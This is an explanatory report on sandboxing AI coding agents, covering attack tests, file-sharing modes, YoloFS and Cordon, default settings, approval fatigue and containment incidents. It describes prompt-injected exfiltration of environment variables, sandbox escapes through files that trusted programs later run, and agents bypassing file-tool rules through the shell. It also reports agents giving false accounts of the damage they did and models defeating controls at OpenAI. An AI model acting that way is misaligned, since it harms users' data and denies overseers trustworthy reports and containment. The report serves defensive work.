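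The testers ran three copies of the coding agent OpenCode with the model Gemma4-31b. One was in a Kata microVM, one in OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside a Kata microVM. The testers tried two attacks on each copy.

The first imitated a prompt injection hidden in the description of a code change. The injected text was an instruction to collect the agent's environment variables, which can include keys, and send them to another server. The testers assumed the injection would succeed and ran the resulting command themselves, without asking the model to read the text. OpenShell's policy allowed connections only to the server that ran the model.

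The second attack used a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary program alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it had permission only to read. Containers built from the same image can share that copy. The testers tried to overwrite part of a harmless text file, then started a new container on the same machine to see whether the change appeared there.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
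|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables to an unapproved server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a shared file through the kernel flaw | No change | Change reached another container | No change |

Each sandbox alone stopped one of the two attacks, and the combination stopped both. Red Hat describes the OpenShell failure in the second test as a compromise of the host. The testers demonstrated a change that spread from one container to another, but an attacker could use the same flaw to alter a program that other containers run.

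This evidence comes from Red Hat, which sells the product that supplied the microVM. The testers tried only six combinations of attack and sandbox, reported one outcome for each, and chose attacks that matched the known gap in each design. The results confirm that the two mechanisms do different jobs, but they don't show how often the combination would stop a determined attacker. The network test was also easy to pass, because the data was going to a server that the policy didn't allow. An attack through an approved service would have been harder to block, and a coding agent that installs packages needs a longer allowlist than the single entry in the test.

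A single product can provide the same protection. Docker Sandboxes and Vercel Sandbox each combine a microVM with a network filter on the host. When OpenShell runs inside the microVM instead, its filter shares a kernel with the agent, so a program that took over that kernel could disable the filter. The program would need to exploit a further flaw to disable a filter on the host.

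## What happens to the files an agent leaves behind

A sandbox limits an agent's processes while they run, but the files they change can stay on the host for years. Ana will open some of those files, build others and perhaps add them all to her project's history. The risk depends partly on how the sandbox shares her folder, because only some methods let her inspect the changes before they reach her computer.

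### Four ways to share a folder

**Writable shared folder.** A bind mount lets a container use a folder on the host. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, the container can write to that folder by default. The container and the host share the same files, so an edit reaches the host as soon as the agent saves it. Docker notes that programs on the host can change these files at the same time. The mount keeps no old versions, so Ana can recover one only from a backup or version control.

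With a **read-only mount**, the agent can read the folder but can't change it. This suits tasks such as explaining an unfamiliar project. Many builds fail, though, because they write their output next to the source code, so the agent needs another folder for its output. Folders mounted inside the shared one also need checking, because on Linux kernels older than 5.12, Docker leaves them writable even if the outer mount is read-only.

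**Private copy.** In Docker Sandboxes' clone mode, the agent works on its own Git clone inside the virtual machine. According to Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes*, the agent commits its changes to a branch, and Ana fetches the branch, compares it with her own and merges it if she approves. Her working files don't change until she merges or checks out the branch. Docker says that removing the sandbox deletes the clone, so Ana loses any work that she hasn't fetched and the agent hasn't pushed elsewhere.

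Clone mode protects the project from changes, but the agent can still read all of it. The sandbox also contains a read-only mount of the whole repository, including files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file containing passwords. To avoid this, Ana can create a sandbox with no host folder and have the agent clone the project from a remote server.

A **copy-on-write layer** gives the agent what looks like an ordinary writable folder, but stores its changes separately and leaves the originals untouched. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes Linux's built-in version, OverlayFS, which combines a lower folder tree holding the originals with an upper tree holding the changes. When a process opens an original for writing, the kernel first copies the whole file into the upper tree. If a process deletes an original, the kernel hides the file by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree.

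OverlayFS has no command for moving the changes into the originals, so a tool built on it has to do that itself. Ana also shouldn't edit the originals while the overlay is in use, because Brown warns that the result is undefined. With a private clone, she can keep working on her own copy.

| Method | When a change reaches the host's files | Can the user discard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writable shared folder | As soon as the agent saves it | Only by restoring an old version from elsewhere |
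| Read-only mount | Never | There is nothing to discard |
| Private copy | When the user merges it or copies it back | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| Copy-on-write layer | When somebody commits the layer | Yes, by deleting the layer |

### Hard links into other folders

A writable shared folder can expose files outside it through hard links, which give one file several names. Docker warns that if a workspace file also has a name somewhere else on the host, the agent can read and change it through the workspace. Docker's file access policies don't prevent this, because they check only the path the agent used.

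This can happen in ordinary projects. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, keeps packages in a central store and hard-links them into each project. An agent that edits a package to fix a bug in one project may therefore change the same package in Ana's other projects.

Clone mode prevents such writes because the host's repository is read-only. OverlayFS normally prevents them too, because copying a file into the upper tree breaks its link to the other names.

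### Project files that run later

Suppose the sandbox works perfectly and the agent has changed nothing outside the project. Ana then types `make` in her own terminal. This runs the commands in the project's Makefile outside the sandbox and with all of Ana's permissions, including any harmful command the agent added.

Docker lists several kinds of project file that can run code in this way:

| File | What can trigger it |
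|---|---|
| Git hooks, in `.git/hooks` | Committing, pushing and other Git actions |
| Build files, such as `Makefile` and `package.json` | Building the project or installing its packages |
| Settings for automated builds, such as `.github/workflows` | Pushing to the server that runs the builds |
| Editor settings, in `.vscode` or `.idea` | Opening the project in the editor |
| Settings for AI tools, in `.claude` or `.codex` | Using the AI tool in the project |

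Codex and Claude Code protect some of these files from sandboxed commands, but not the build files. With Docker's default shared folder, the agent can change everything in the table.

Docker advises users to treat files changed in a sandbox like "a pull request from an untrusted contributor". A pull request is a proposed change that a project's owner reviews before accepting. Ana should review the files before she commits, builds or opens the project in her editor, since each of these can run code. `git diff`, the usual command for listing changes, doesn't show files inside `.git`, so Docker tells users to check the hooks there separately.

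Clone mode makes the review easier because fetching a branch transfers commits, which don't include hooks, so a hook that the agent wrote stays in the sandbox. But a changed Makefile is part of a commit and will reach the host if Ana merges it without noticing. Until she has read the changes, it is safer to run new builds and tests inside the sandbox.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could escape their sandboxes, almost always by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The vendors disagreed about how serious this was. OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw, and Cursor fixed the flaws in its product. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker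 would need to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch the reported flaws.

Google's condition matters for developers who open only their own code. It offers little reassurance to someone who uses an agent to examine strangers' repositories, because that person needs protection from hostile instructions in the repository. Pillar sells a product that monitors developers' computers, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the vendors' fixes confirm that most of the flaws were real.

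### 290 reports of misused files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis of file damage by agents. "YOLO mode" commonly means letting an agent act without asking for approval. The paper analyzes 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly issues that users filed on GitHub. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Of these reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

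The researchers analyzed the effects in the 207 reports of harm or attacks. Each percentage excludes reports that didn't give the relevant information.

- **Type of harm:** 44% involved unwanted writing, such as replacing a file's contents with a placeholder, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets.
- **Location:** 42% involved files outside the project.
- **The agent's reaction:** In 68% the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.
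- **Recovery:** 31% were easy to repair, for example with Git, and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% caused at least some permanent loss.

Many of the 290 reported problems had several causes. In 168, the model contributed by making a mistake or following an injected instruction. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218, including 77 in which an agent could use the shell to get around a rule on its file tools. In 41, the sandbox was a poor fit for the task. It sometimes blocked legitimate work, which led users to turn it off, and sometimes allowed damage to files inside its limits.

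Like the reports of home-directory deletions, these figures can't measure how often agents damage files. They probably also overstate how quickly users notice the harm. Users noticed at once in 83% of the reports that gave this information, but people don't report missing files they never notice. The location figure is more useful. Since 42% of reports involved files outside the project, an undo method that covers only the project folder would miss a large part of the problem.

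### How YoloFS holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits on top of the computer's existing one. The agent's commands access all the computer's files through YoloFS, which holds back every change they make, inside or outside the project, until the user decides what to do with it.

YoloFS keeps the contents of new and changed files in a separate store. A map in kernel memory shows where to find the contents of each changed path, and a journal on disk records every change to the map.

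Suppose Ana's project contains `draft.txt`, `final.txt` and `photo.jpg`. The agent edits the draft, deletes the old final version, and gives the draft its name.

| Agent's action | Change to the map | What the agent sees | Ana's original files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits `draft.txt` | `draft.txt` points to staged file 1, an edited copy in the store | Edited `draft.txt`, `final.txt`, `photo.jpg` | Unchanged |
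| Deletes `final.txt` | `final.txt` is marked absent | Edited `draft.txt`, `photo.jpg` | Unchanged |
| Renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt` | `final.txt` points to staged file 1, and `draft.txt` is marked absent | `final.txt` with the edited draft's text, `photo.jpg` | Unchanged |

When Ana reviews the session, YoloFS compares the final map with her disk and lists the net changes, with `draft.txt` deleted and `final.txt` modified. If she commits, YoloFS replaces `final.txt` with staged file 1 and deletes `draft.txt`. If she aborts, it clears the store and the journal, and all three originals remain as she left them. She can also leave the changes staged and decide later. In a writable shared folder, the second step would have destroyed the old text of `final.txt`.

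The map also lets YoloFS rename a file without copying it, by recording that the new name points to the original file. If the agent renamed a 20-gigabyte video under OverlayFS, the filesystem would copy the whole file into its upper tree.

Only the user may commit or abort. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root file system, so the kernel can identify them and refuse their requests to commit changes or alter the access rules.

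The agent can undo changes itself, but only staged ones. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can still see what went wrong.

Undoing changes doesn't help once the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also has access rules. A rule can allow access to a path, deny it, make the path read-only, or require the user's approval for every access or only for writes. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command opens files in their home directory. If a build script tries to read Ana's login key, YoloFS pauses the script and shows her the path and the program's name. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

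### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. In others, the harmful code was in a compiled program that the agent couldn't easily read. They tested Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without YoloFS. They gave the agents no extra instruction to look for damage.

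| Agent | Result in 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Noticed and undid the damage in 8, accepted it in 3 |
| Claude Code | Caused the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user to let the command run outside its sandbox in all 11 |
| Copilot | Caused the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Caused the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |

In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage under YoloFS, the changes looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent treated this as normal. The changes were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them.

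This is good evidence that agents catch more mistakes when they can see what a command did to the files, but it is weaker evidence about real projects. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. A large build can change thousands of files. No people reviewed the staged changes, so the tests don't show whether a user would have caught the three that the agent missed. An attacker would also try to make a change look like part of the job. If Ana commits a harmful Makefile, it will run just as it would have without YoloFS.

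A second experiment counted how often agents interrupted the user during 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average. Without it, Claude Code completed 98% and interrupted the user 0.9 times. Codex interrupted the user as often as Claude Code did with YoloFS, and completed every task. A program answered all the prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the experiment couldn't test whether a person would make better decisions about paths than about commands.

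YoloFS was also fast, taking about as long to read and write a large file as Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS on the same work. It also couldn't keep more than about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down.

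### Sandlock's copy-on-write workspace

Sandlock, the process sandbox by Wang and Zheng, can also hold back file changes. When a command or stage ends, Sandlock's policy determines whether to merge the changes into the originals (`COMMIT`), discard them (`ABORT`), or leave them for inspection (`KEEP`). A dry-run option previews the changes. In the example with Ana's draft, the agent would see the same files as under YoloFS, and `ABORT` would leave the same three originals.

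In YoloFS, the user decides what happens to the agent's changes, while in Sandlock that decision belongs to whoever writes the policy, often the developer of the application that starts the sandbox. If that application always uses `COMMIT`, the changes reach Ana's files without review. For unknown code, `KEEP` or a dry run is better.

Sandlock is easier to install than YoloFS. YoloFS runs inside the kernel, so an administrator has to load it, and it supports only two kernel versions. Sandlock's default method needs no special rights, because its supervisor intercepts file operations and redirects writes to a separate folder.

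Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, a copy-on-write file system that does not call the supervisor for every file operation. According to *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), several agents can work on parallel BranchFS branches of one folder, but when one branch commits, the others become invalid. This prevents agents from mixing incompatible changes, but the slower agents lose their work.

In tests by Zhong and colleagues, operations such as renaming and listing files took more than 20 times as long on BranchFS as on the other file systems, and a kernel build that normally took 20 seconds took over two minutes longer. A bug then stopped the test. The researchers were comparing BranchFS with their own system, but results this poor are a reason to prefer Sandlock's default method for now. That method also needs more testing, since none of the ten checks that Wang and Zheng ran on Sandlock involved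 committing or discarding changes.

### Version control as the only undo

Many developers rely on Git to reverse an agent's mistakes. It works well for a bad edit to a file that Git tracks, provided the user committed a good version first. Zhong and colleagues point out several gaps:

- Git doesn't cover files outside the repository, so it couldn't have restored the documents lost in the home-directory deletions.
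- It skips files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files.
- It can't restore work that nobody had committed.
- It stores its history in the `.git` folder, which an agent with write access can damage or delete. This happened in the September 2026 case of the Windows junctions.

Pushing the project to another computer before the agent starts preserves a copy of the original files, as long as the agent doesn't hold a credential that lets it delete or overwrite that copy.

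In the example with Ana's draft, Git could restore both text files if she had committed them. But if `final.txt` was on the ignore list, its old text would be gone.

Some harnesses have an undo command, but it may cover less than users expect. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before its editing tools change it. Anthropic warns that restoring these copies doesn't reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless an editing tool had also changed that file. The feature also doesn't track edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Anthropic says that the restore skips symbolic links and hard links, and that the feature doesn't replace version control.

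OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, had the same problem with shell commands. Its first undo log recorded only changes made through its own file tools, so it missed, for example, a file that a package installer had rewritten. According to its developer's paper, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), OpenDev now keeps a second, hidden Git repository and records the project's state there after each step that changes files. This catches the effects of shell commands without touching the user's own Git history. But it follows the project's ignore list, so ignored files remain unprotected, and the hidden repository is in the user's home directory, where an unconfined agent could delete it.

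### Secrets, messages and remote changes

Copy-on-write and version control can restore only files. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as reversible only if the system running the agent can undo it alone. The system can restore a local file from a recent snapshot, but it can't take back an email or a public post, or recover a file deleted from a server it doesn't control.

Disclosed secrets are the clearest example of harm that discarding file changes can't undo. If a script reads Ana's login key and sends it to a stranger, the stranger still has the key after Ana discards the script's changes, so she has to replace it on every server that accepts it. Discarding changes also doesn't retract private text that the agent has posted publicly, and unlike a key, that text can't be replaced.

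Restoring an earlier state can cause new harm. If an agent crashes after sending a payment and the harness restores it to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. Services often detect such repeats by looking for an identical request, but a model rarely writes the same request twice. In experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026), agents produced different tool calls after a restore, and the duplicates got past the checks.

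A system can reduce these risks by delaying outside effects until they have been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies copy-on-write to local files and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all of the agent's steps together, then releases or blocks the outbox. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but Cordon records that the message's content came from the log and can block it.

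Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while versions of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers adapted those defenses themselves, so the comparison may favor Cordon. Delay also doesn't suit every action, because an agent that asks a remote service for data usually needs the answer before it can continue.

Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep a record and help with compensation, such as a correction or a refund. Sandlock doesn't hold back network traffic, though Wang and Zheng suggest a later version could store outgoing web requests until the user commits the files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

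## Whether the sandbox is switched on and what it covers

A sandbox limits only the processes that run inside it. Claude Code and Codex use much the same operating-system mechanisms on macOS and Linux, but Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Even then, some of Claude Code's tools run outside the sandbox.

### Defaults in the main coding agents

Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Ana can turn it on for one project by typing `/sandbox` in a session, or for all her projects by setting `sandbox.enabled` to `true` in her user settings. The sandbox doesn't work on native Windows, so she would have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

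According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. This gives a new user some protection, because the classifier may stop a dangerous command. But if it approves one by mistake and the sandbox is off, the command runs with all of Ana's permissions.

According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex on a user's computer runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and allows writing only in the workspace. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode instead. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) still describes a sandbox that enforces file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

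| Agent | Sandbox at first start |
|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | On, with the network off |
| Claude Code on macOS, Linux or WSL2 | Off |
| Claude Code on native Windows | Not available |
| OpenClaw | Off |
| Jan's command-line agent | Off |
| An agent started through Docker Sandboxes or SideKernel | On, around the whole agent |

Prasakis lists Gemini CLI and Grok Build among the agents with built-in sandboxes. A built-in sandbox may not be switched on, so users of these agents should check whether it is on in their own installation.

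A sandbox can also be on but leave network access unrestricted. If a Codex user turns on network access for commands, those commands can contact any address on the internet. To restrict them to a list of domains, the user also has to turn on a separate feature, `network_proxy`, which is off by default. Turning on `network_proxy` alone has no effect, because the network stays off.

### When the sandbox cannot start

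On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and a relay program called socat. If either is missing, or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Ana could therefore turn on the sandbox on her laptop, copy her settings to a server that lacks socat, and run the agent unsandboxed there.

Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. The default is convenient for someone who treats the sandbox as an extra precaution, but it is the wrong choice for someone who turned the sandbox on to run a stranger's code. Anthropic suggests the stricter setting for organizations that require sandboxing, though it prevents Claude Code from starting on native Windows.

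Sandboxes often fail to start inside containers, because the container may block the kernel features they need. In that case, OpenAI advises Codex users to configure the container to provide the isolation and then turn off Codex's own sandbox, which leaves the container as the only boundary. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's login details, and recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

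Claude Code has a weaker mode, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, for the same situation. It lets bubblewrap start but exposes information about other processes in the container. Anthropic recommends it only if the container already provides enough isolation.

Anthropic also publishes its sandbox runtime as a separate program that can confine any process. If its usual settings file doesn't exist, the runtime still starts, but it blocks the network and allows writing in only a few folders. This is safer than running unconfined, but any rules the user wrote to hide particular files won't apply. Anthropic therefore warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. If the file exists but is empty or invalid, the runtime won't start.

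### One command or the whole agent

With a per-command sandbox, the harness stays outside and starts each shell command in confinement. With a whole-agent sandbox, the harness itself runs inside, and so does everything it starts. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code is per-command, and Anthropic lists what it leaves out:

| Outside the sandbox | What it is | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read, Edit and Write | Built-in tools with which the harness opens files itself | Permission rules |
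| WebFetch and WebSearch | Built-in tools for reading and searching the web | Permission rules |
| Hooks | Commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, such as after an edit | Only the user's own account permissions |
| Local MCP servers | Add-on programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard | Permission rules for calls by the model, but only account permissions for the program itself |
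| Helper programs | For example, a command that fills in the status line | Only the user's own account permissions |
| Computer use | The model's control of applications on the real desktop | A prompt for each application |

Subagents do fall under the sandbox, because they run in the same process as the main session and use its settings.

Because of these gaps, some sandbox rules cover less than they seem to. If Ana adds `~/keys` to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, shell commands can't read the folder, but the Read tool still might. A permission rule that denies Read access to the folder is better, because Claude Code applies it to its file tools and also adds it to the sandbox. The sandbox's list of allowed domains has a similar gap, since it doesn't restrict WebFetch.

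MCP servers are probably the most serious omission, since each one runs with the user's full access and may be somebody else's code. Users can confine a server separately with Anthropic's runtime or with the `codex sandbox` command, for which Bolin includes an example. Codex always asks for approval before a tool call that a server labels as destructive, but a hostile server could leave the label out.

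A whole-agent sandbox covers all these tools, provided they run locally as part of the session. It also has to include whatever the harness needs, normally including a connection to the model provider, login details and write access to the harness's settings. Anthropic advises users of its runtime to block writes to the settings that hold hooks and permission rules, so that a confined session can't loosen the limits on a later one.

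On Linux, the runtime also decides which files to protect only when it starts. If the agent later clones another repository, the runtime doesn't protect that repository's Git hooks, so the user should review them afterwards. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it protects those hooks too.

Codex's cloud version runs the whole agent in a container on OpenAI's servers. A setup phase can use the network to install software and has access to any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default.

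Anthropic says the per-command sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended runs and recommends putting the whole process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's runtime. Users can also keep the per-command sandbox on inside a container, so that shell commands have tighter limits than the harness.

### Approval prompts and enforcement

A person answering an approval prompt has to judge a command before it runs, mainly from its text. Suppose Ana approves `npm test`, and the project's test script tries to delete her photos. Her approval covers both the tests and the deletion, but the sandbox can block the deletion because the photos are outside the workspace.

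Codex has separate settings for the two controls. The table shows four of the combinations that OpenAI documents.

| Sandbox | Approvals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace writable | On request | Codex works freely in the workspace and asks before going further |
| Workspace writable | Never | Codex never asks and has to work within the sandbox |
| Read-only | On request | Codex reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
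| Full access | Never | Codex has no sandbox and never asks |

The second and fourth combinations both run without prompts, but only the second protects files outside the workspace. A user who wants fewer interruptions can turn off the prompts and leave the sandbox on.

Commands run in Claude Code's sandbox still go through the usual approval process unless the user chooses auto-allow mode, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. In that mode, a shell command can change project files without the user's approval, even if the user has set Claude Code to ask before its editing tools change them. Claude Code still applies some checks, such as extra review of commands it recognizes as deleting a critical folder.

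A model that reviews actions on the user's behalf is still an approval step. Anthropic calls its classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Codex's optional reviewer checks only requests that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Even with this safeguard, the reviewer can misjudge a request and let a harmful command run outside the sandbox.

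### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and gave it as a reason for adding the sandbox to Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before most commands and edits. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Anthropic didn't say how many people the figure covers, what work they were doing or how it counted the prompts. A large reduction is unsurprising, because the feature was designed to run sandboxed commands without asking. The figure is good evidence that a sandbox can make an agent less annoying to use, but it doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully or that fewer harmful actions got through.

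CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure how often such approvals caused harm.

### Retries and exceptions

Some prompts ask whether a command may leave the sandbox, and these deserve the most attention. In Claude Code, Anthropic describes the usual sequence:

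1. A command fails in the sandbox, for example because it needs a host that the user hasn't allowed.
2. The model reads the error and may request the same command again with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`.
3. Claude Code decides whether to allow the retry, according to the permission mode.
4. If it allows the retry, the command runs with no file or network limits from the sandbox.

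| Permission mode | Who decides on the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user, in a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
| Auto | The classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody; Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody; the command runs |

A rule Ana added earlier can also allow an unsandboxed retry. For example, if she allowed every `curl` command to avoid prompts about downloads, a failed `curl` command can run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. She can require a prompt for every unsandboxed retry by adding a rule for the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter.

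Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries, which is safer for unfamiliar code. This setting applies only while the sandbox is running, so Ana also needs `failIfUnavailable` in case the sandbox can't start.

Codex can also ask to leave its sandbox, as it did throughout the hidden-damage tests by Zhong and colleagues.

Users can also exempt commands permanently. Commands on Claude Code's `excludedCommands` list, which is for tools such as Docker that don't work in the sandbox, always run outside it, subject to the usual approvals. The exemption can cover more than the user intended. For example, `docker compose` follows instructions in a project file that the agent can edit, so the agent could change that file from inside the sandbox and then use `docker compose` to carry out the changes outside. If a tool needs only one more folder or host, Anthropic recommends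 allowing access to it and keeping the tool in the sandbox.

A project's settings file can also add exemptions, which is a problem if a stranger wrote the project. If Ana starts the session with unsandboxed retries turned off through the `--settings` option, Claude Code 2.1.285 and later ignores project settings that loosen the sandbox. Turning them off in her user settings blocks the retries but leaves the project's other sandbox settings in force.

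### Why many users have no sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. The 35 could give more than one reason:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | Respondents, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 (60%) |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 (31%) |
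| Thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort | 9 (26%) |
| Considered the agent's built-in sandbox sufficient | 7 (20%) |
| Had looked into it and found it too difficult | 4 (11%) |

Lack of awareness was a more common reason for not using a sandbox than difficulty, which suggests that turning sandboxes on by default would reach many people who would never look for one.

The seven people who relied on a built-in sandbox said they had never used an isolation environment, but some may have had one running, especially if they used Codex. If all seven did, the share of people currently using one would rise from 38% to 49%. However, 59 of the 68 people used Claude Code, so some of the seven may have been relying on a sandbox that was off.

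Setup and compatibility were the main complaints among the 33 current and former users. Eight said they had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with networking, such as opening a test website running in the sandbox. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, but six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

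Prasakis warns that the survey was informal. About a third of the agent users worked in security, so he thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. He also wrote the answer options, which may have steered people towards the barriers he had in mind. The reasons are still useful as a list of what to fix, even if the percentages would differ in another group.

### How to test a sandbox

A user can test a sandbox without touching anything valuable. The test below tries to write outside the workspace, read a dummy secret and contact an unapproved address. It suits a per-command sandbox on macOS or Linux.

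1. In an ordinary terminal, Ana creates a folder called `~/sandbox-test` and puts a file in it called `secret.txt`, containing the words "not a real secret". She adds the folder to the paths that the agent may not read.
2. She runs the three commands in the table herself. All three should succeed. If one fails here, its failure in the sandbox would prove nothing. She then deletes `~/sandbox-probe`.
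3. She starts the agent in a different folder, with its usual settings, and asks it to run the same three commands with its shell tool. If it asks to contact the new address or to retry a command outside the sandbox, she declines.
4. She reads the output of each command, rather than the model's summary, and checks from her own terminal whether `~/sandbox-probe` exists.

| Command | Result if the limit works | Likely causes if it succeeds |
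|---|---|---|
| `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | An error, and no new file on the host | The sandbox is off, or the home directory is writable |
| `cat ~/sandbox-test/secret.txt` | An error | The sandbox is off, or the read rule didn't load |
| `curl https://example.com` | A refused or failed connection | The network is open, or an existing rule allows the site |

Without the read rule from the first step, both Codex and Claude Code would print the dummy secret by default. In a container, `touch` may succeed harmlessly because `~` is the container's own home directory, so Ana checks the host.

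To test the sandbox, the agent has to run the commands itself. Anthropic says that commands a user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's sandbox without involving the model, and on macOS it can also log what the sandbox refused. This is a quick way to test a set of rules, but an agent session may be using different ones.

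Ana should then ask the agent to read the dummy file with its built-in file tool and open the web page with its web tool. In Claude Code, either tool may work even if all three shell commands failed. Any MCP server needs its own test. Finally, she should delete the test files.

If the commands fail as expected, the basic limits apply to that tool under those settings. The test doesn't include escape attempts, so it can't reveal a flaw that an attacker might exploit. The test is worth repeating after an update because both products change often.

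### Containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, models in security tests at Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems on the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with an outside partner, which left internet access open in environments that Anthropic and the partner believed were offline. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. At OpenAI, the models defeated working controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to misaligned behavior by the models, unknown flaws in a shared service, missing monitoring and a failure to act on early warnings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company has since moved frontier training and evaluation to offline environments and used its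 strongest models to attack the boundaries. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

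## When inspecting unknown code or files calls for isolation

People often ask an agent to inspect code or files because they don't trust them. A developer gets a project from a recruiter, or a PDF from an unknown address, and wants to know what it is before using it. Inspecting a project may itself run code that a stranger wrote, even though it sounds safer than running the project.

### Four questions to ask first

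Before the agent starts, its user can ask four questions:

1. Will any step execute the content? If so, or if the user can't tell, the work needs a sandbox that would hold against a hostile author.
2. What software must parse it? Complicated formats need complicated programs, and a crafted file may exploit a flaw in one of them. Such a program should run in a sandbox too.
3. What could a misled agent reach? The user should remove any private files, credentials and network access that the task doesn't need.
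4. Could the user undo the result? A disposable copy takes care of changed files, but nothing can recall a leaked key or a sent message.

One serious risk is enough to call for precautions, even if the other risks are low. Suppose Ana wants a summary of a plain text file from a stranger. Nothing executes the file, and little software has to parse it. But if her agent can read her mail and send messages, an instruction hidden in the file could make the agent leak private information, which she couldn't undo. Running the agent in a virtual machine wouldn't prevent this if it could still use her mail account, so she should disconnect the account instead.

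### How inspection becomes execution

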